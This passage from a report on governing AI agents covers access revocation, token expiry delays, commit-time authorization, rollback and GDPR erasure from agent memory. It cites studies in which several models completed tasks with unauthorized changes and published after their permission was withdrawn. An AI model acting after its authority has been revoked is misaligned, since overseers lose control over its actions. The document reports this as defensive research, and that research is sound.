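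In a test of 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 included an agent with more than one parent. A simple cascade, which revokes all of a revoked agent's descendants, would have cut off an agent that still had a valid parent in 320 recorded cases. VERA preserved access in all of them. Liu and colleagues also show the opposite error, in which a cascade stops at the edge of one organisation's systems and a child agent in another's keeps access it should have lost. VERA determines which agents should lose access but does not notify the services involved, and notifying them causes much of the delay in revoking access.

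### Up to an hour after the decision

Many access tokens are self-contained, so the receiving service checks the signature, permissions and expiry time without contacting the issuer. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that such a service cannot detect a later revocation. If C1 received a one-hour token at 2:59 p.m. and the administrator revoked P at 3:00, C1 can keep reading invoices until 3:59. At one request every two seconds, C1 can make 1,770 requests in those 59 minutes.

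The exposure can be longer if C1 may still delegate. Suppose the server lets C1 exchange its token at 3:58 for a child's token that lasts a full hour. The child can then act until 4:58, and could do the same for a child of its own. With one-hour tokens and n such exchanges, the upper limit is

(n + 1) × 1 hour

Under the attenuation rule, a child's permission must expire no later than its parent's, so the limit is again one hour, however long the chain is.

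A company can shorten the delay by using shorter-lived tokens or by checking every request centrally. The table compares the overhead for the earlier tree of 156 agents, if each agent runs for an hour and makes a request every two seconds.

| Design | Longest delay after revocation | Token renewals or checks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 60 minutes | 156 |
| Five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 1,872 |
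| Central check of every request | Almost none | 280,800 |

With the central check, every agent also stops if the authorization server fails. That may be acceptable for payments but not for looking up public prices, so a company could reasonably use different designs for the two.

The issuer can also notify services when it revokes access. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes such a system for Entra. Microsoft had tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk. Notification of a critical event normally arrives almost at once, but can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens in this system can last up to 28 hours, so a service that missed a notification could accept a revoked token for much longer than before. Changes to group membership can take a day to take effect. The critical events that Microsoft lists all concern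 user accounts, so a company should test whether disabling an agent's identity also notifies services.

The one-hour delay also applies to people when a service does not use notifications. Microsoft warns that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to detect that a user's account has been deleted. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft standard for revoking all of a user's tokens with one request, requires cancelling refresh tokens but states that cancelling access tokens may not be technically feasible.

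### Checking permission at the moment of commit

Even instant revocation can come too late. Suppose the payment system checks the manager's approval at 3:00:00, the manager withdraws it at 3:00:01, and the payment goes out at 3:00:02. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization. A change commits at the last point where the system could still have withheld it, and the service making the change must check permission in the same indivisible step. For a supplier payment, five conditions would have to hold:

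1. The approval is still in force.
2. The facts behind it, such as the amount owed, have not changed.
3. Any steps that had to come first are complete.
4. The payment matches what the manager approved, including the supplier and the amount.
5. Nobody has cancelled the task through which the agent is acting.

A single approval must meet every condition for payment. Suppose the manager approves an invoice, Birch then corrects it, and the manager approves the new version but later withdraws that second approval. A program that checked each condition separately could still pay the corrected invoice, which nobody currently approves, because the first approval is still in force and the second was for the current version.

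Santos-Grueiro first examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change, such as someone rewriting a script.

In the next test, five models worked on 18 office-style tasks, with instructions to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. During most runs, a change removed the agent's authority. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change when nothing outside the model checked permission.

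| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. Without a notice, the agents could not discover 22 of the 36 changes, so the models could not have avoided many of these failures. The stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but all of them except GPT-5.6 Sol often did not use the status tool. A company should therefore tell its agents about a revocation and still check permission at commit, since the revocation may come after the agent last checked.

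In a coding test, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to publish after the agent had seen the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published anyway in all 12 runs without a permission check and in none of the 12 runs with one. The absence of violations with the check is unsurprising, because the check enforces the same rule that defines a violation. It is more useful to know that in 11 of the runs with the check, the agents went on to publish to a test site for which they had separate approval, as their instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond of delay on average compared with a simpler permission check.

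The method has a gap when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The first service issues a single-use reservation, which remains valid until it expires even if the manager withdraws the approval. Santos-Grueiro notes that the same can happen with reservations in Peng and Wu's MasuGate. Commit-time authorization also requires that every change pass through the checking service and that the policy list every relevant fact. The tasks were synthetic, and 13 of the 17 advisories concerned one product, so the results do not show how common such failures are.

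### Which actions can be undone

D had valid permission every time it wrote a wrong score, so a permission check at commit would have let those changes through. The company needs to roll them back instead.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore. To undo changes there, engineers often use the saga pattern, from 1987 database research. They divide a long task into steps and give each one a compensating action, such as cancelling an order. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it plans the task, while STRATUS has an "Undo Agent" that works back through a list of completed actions.

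It is safer to delay an action that cannot be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The Atomix system makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole task is ready to commit. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

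In tests with GPT-4.1 on simulated shop tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults into tool calls at a rate of 30%. Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leaving unwanted effects, compared with 0–7% for most alternatives. Restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint did almost as well, at 53%, but it cannot unsend an email. Atomix's main advantage is that it holds back actions that cannot be undone. In another test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of 500 invalid ones. This safeguard depends on developers classifying each action correctly.

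Atomix does not itself check whether an approval is still valid. When Santos-Grueiro combined it with an ordinary check of the data, the combination published ten changes, six of them without valid approval. With commit-time authorization added, it published only the four that had valid approval.

For the purchasing department, the possibilities look like this:

| Action | Possible remedy | What remains |
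|---|---|---|
| Changing a score on a branch | Discard the branch | Usually nothing |
| Changing a score in supplier_scores | Restore the old value | Decisions based on the wrong score |
| Placing an order | Cancel it | Perhaps a fee |
| Completing a payment | Ask for the money back | A loss if the supplier refuses |
| Emailing a confidential price | None | The recipient knows the price |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | None | The loss |

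*Task-State Governance* (2026) warns against an "undo" button that hides these differences. Its design shows the user which steps the system can and cannot reverse. A person should approve any irreversible step before the system takes it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related rule that lets an agent take such a step only if the system's policy explicitly authorises it.

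Restoring an old value can erase valid changes that other agents have made since. Suppose D raised Birch's score from 58 to 91 and another agent then deducted five points for late deliveries, which left 86. Restoring 58 would erase the deduction, while subtracting the 33 points D wrongly added gives the correct score, 53. The company can work this out only if it recorded both changes. Ding and colleagues found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed, and point out that a system must record an action's effects at the time to be able to reverse it later.

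### Deciding what to delete

Deleting everything P's agents made would be simple, but it would also remove scores that buyers need and evidence that the company may want. For each artifact, somebody should find out four things:

- **Owner:** who can say whether the company still needs it? For an orphaned agent, the department that uses its output should decide.
- **Expiry date:** did anyone set one? A temporary file should have one from the start, so that keeping it requires a decision and deleting it does not.
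- **Dependants:** which reports, agents or people use it? Access logs help, but a quarterly report may not appear in last month's log.
- **Legal hold:** has the company's lawyer ordered staff to preserve it for a dispute or investigation? Such an order overrides the expiry date.

Suppose the company is now in a dispute with Birch over its prices.

| Artifact | What the company finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
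| D's nightly job and credential | Only D uses them | Disable both immediately |
| D's definition | Evidence in the dispute | Archive it where no agent can run it |
| D's wrong scores | Buyers use the table, and the dispute concerns the old values | Correct the table and preserve the old values separately |
| C2's old branch | No owner, dependants or legal hold | Block access for 30 days, then delete it |

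The company should first disable the job and the credential, then preserve the evidence, and only then delete anything. OpenAI's accidental deletion of its agents' message board shows the danger of deleting first. Blocking access for a while before deletion is an easy way to discover a forgotten dependant, although a 30-day block would miss the quarterly report.

### When a salesperson asks for erasure

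Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when it relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. *The Right to Be Remembered* (2025) notes that the duty can apply even to accurate, current data. Exceptions include data that the law requires an organisation to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. The organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done.

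Suppose a former salesperson at Birch asks the purchasing company to erase her data. Her name is on the invoices, and C1 copied it into a note in supplier_scores. P later read the note and saved a memory entry: "Birch's contact gives bigger discounts when she is behind on her sales target." The company may have to keep the invoices for tax purposes, but that does not justify keeping the note or the memory entry.

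A search for a person's name would find a note that names her but miss a memory entry that is about her without naming her. Makovska (2026), in *Memory Undone*, explains that deletion has to reach copies, caches and derived data, in systems that engineers mostly designed to accumulate data. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that deleting a message from a language model service does not remove everything derived from it, such as a rephrased version in another session. It proposes recording which earlier messages each new message depended on, so that deleting a message also deletes those derived from it.

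Deleting data from backups is harder, because a company often cannot edit them. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) presents Linera, a memory system that uses cryptographic erasure. It encrypts memories and, when someone asks to erase a message, destroys the keys to that message and to everything derived from it. The backups still contain the encrypted text, but nobody can read it.

This can erase far more than the person asked for. If a memory entry draws on f messages and people have a share p of all messages erased, the chance that the entry survives is about

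(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are erased, a memory entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 200 has a 13% chance. *Forget the Lineage* therefore recommends that agents write memories from small amounts of context. The paper's method misses data that a tool reads outside the system, and destroying a key cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

Without provenance, the company may be unable to show that it has complied. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they follow its principles, including the rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. If nobody recorded which memories came from the invoices, the company can delete every entry it finds but cannot show that it found them all. It could erase the purchasing agents' entire memory, including the backups, but it would lose everything useful in it and still miss any copies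 that agents had saved in places the company does not know about.

Training a model on the agents' records would make deletion harder, because the model's weights might then contain data that nobody can simply remove. According to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that language models do not store personal data in their weights. The European Data Protection Board holds that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A company can avoid the question by keeping personal data out of its training material.

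The provenance record may contain the salesperson's name, and deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log would break its chain of hashes. The company can avoid this by encrypting personal details before they enter the log and keeping a separate key for each person. Destroying her key would make her details unreadable, but the hashes would still match because they cover the encrypted text.
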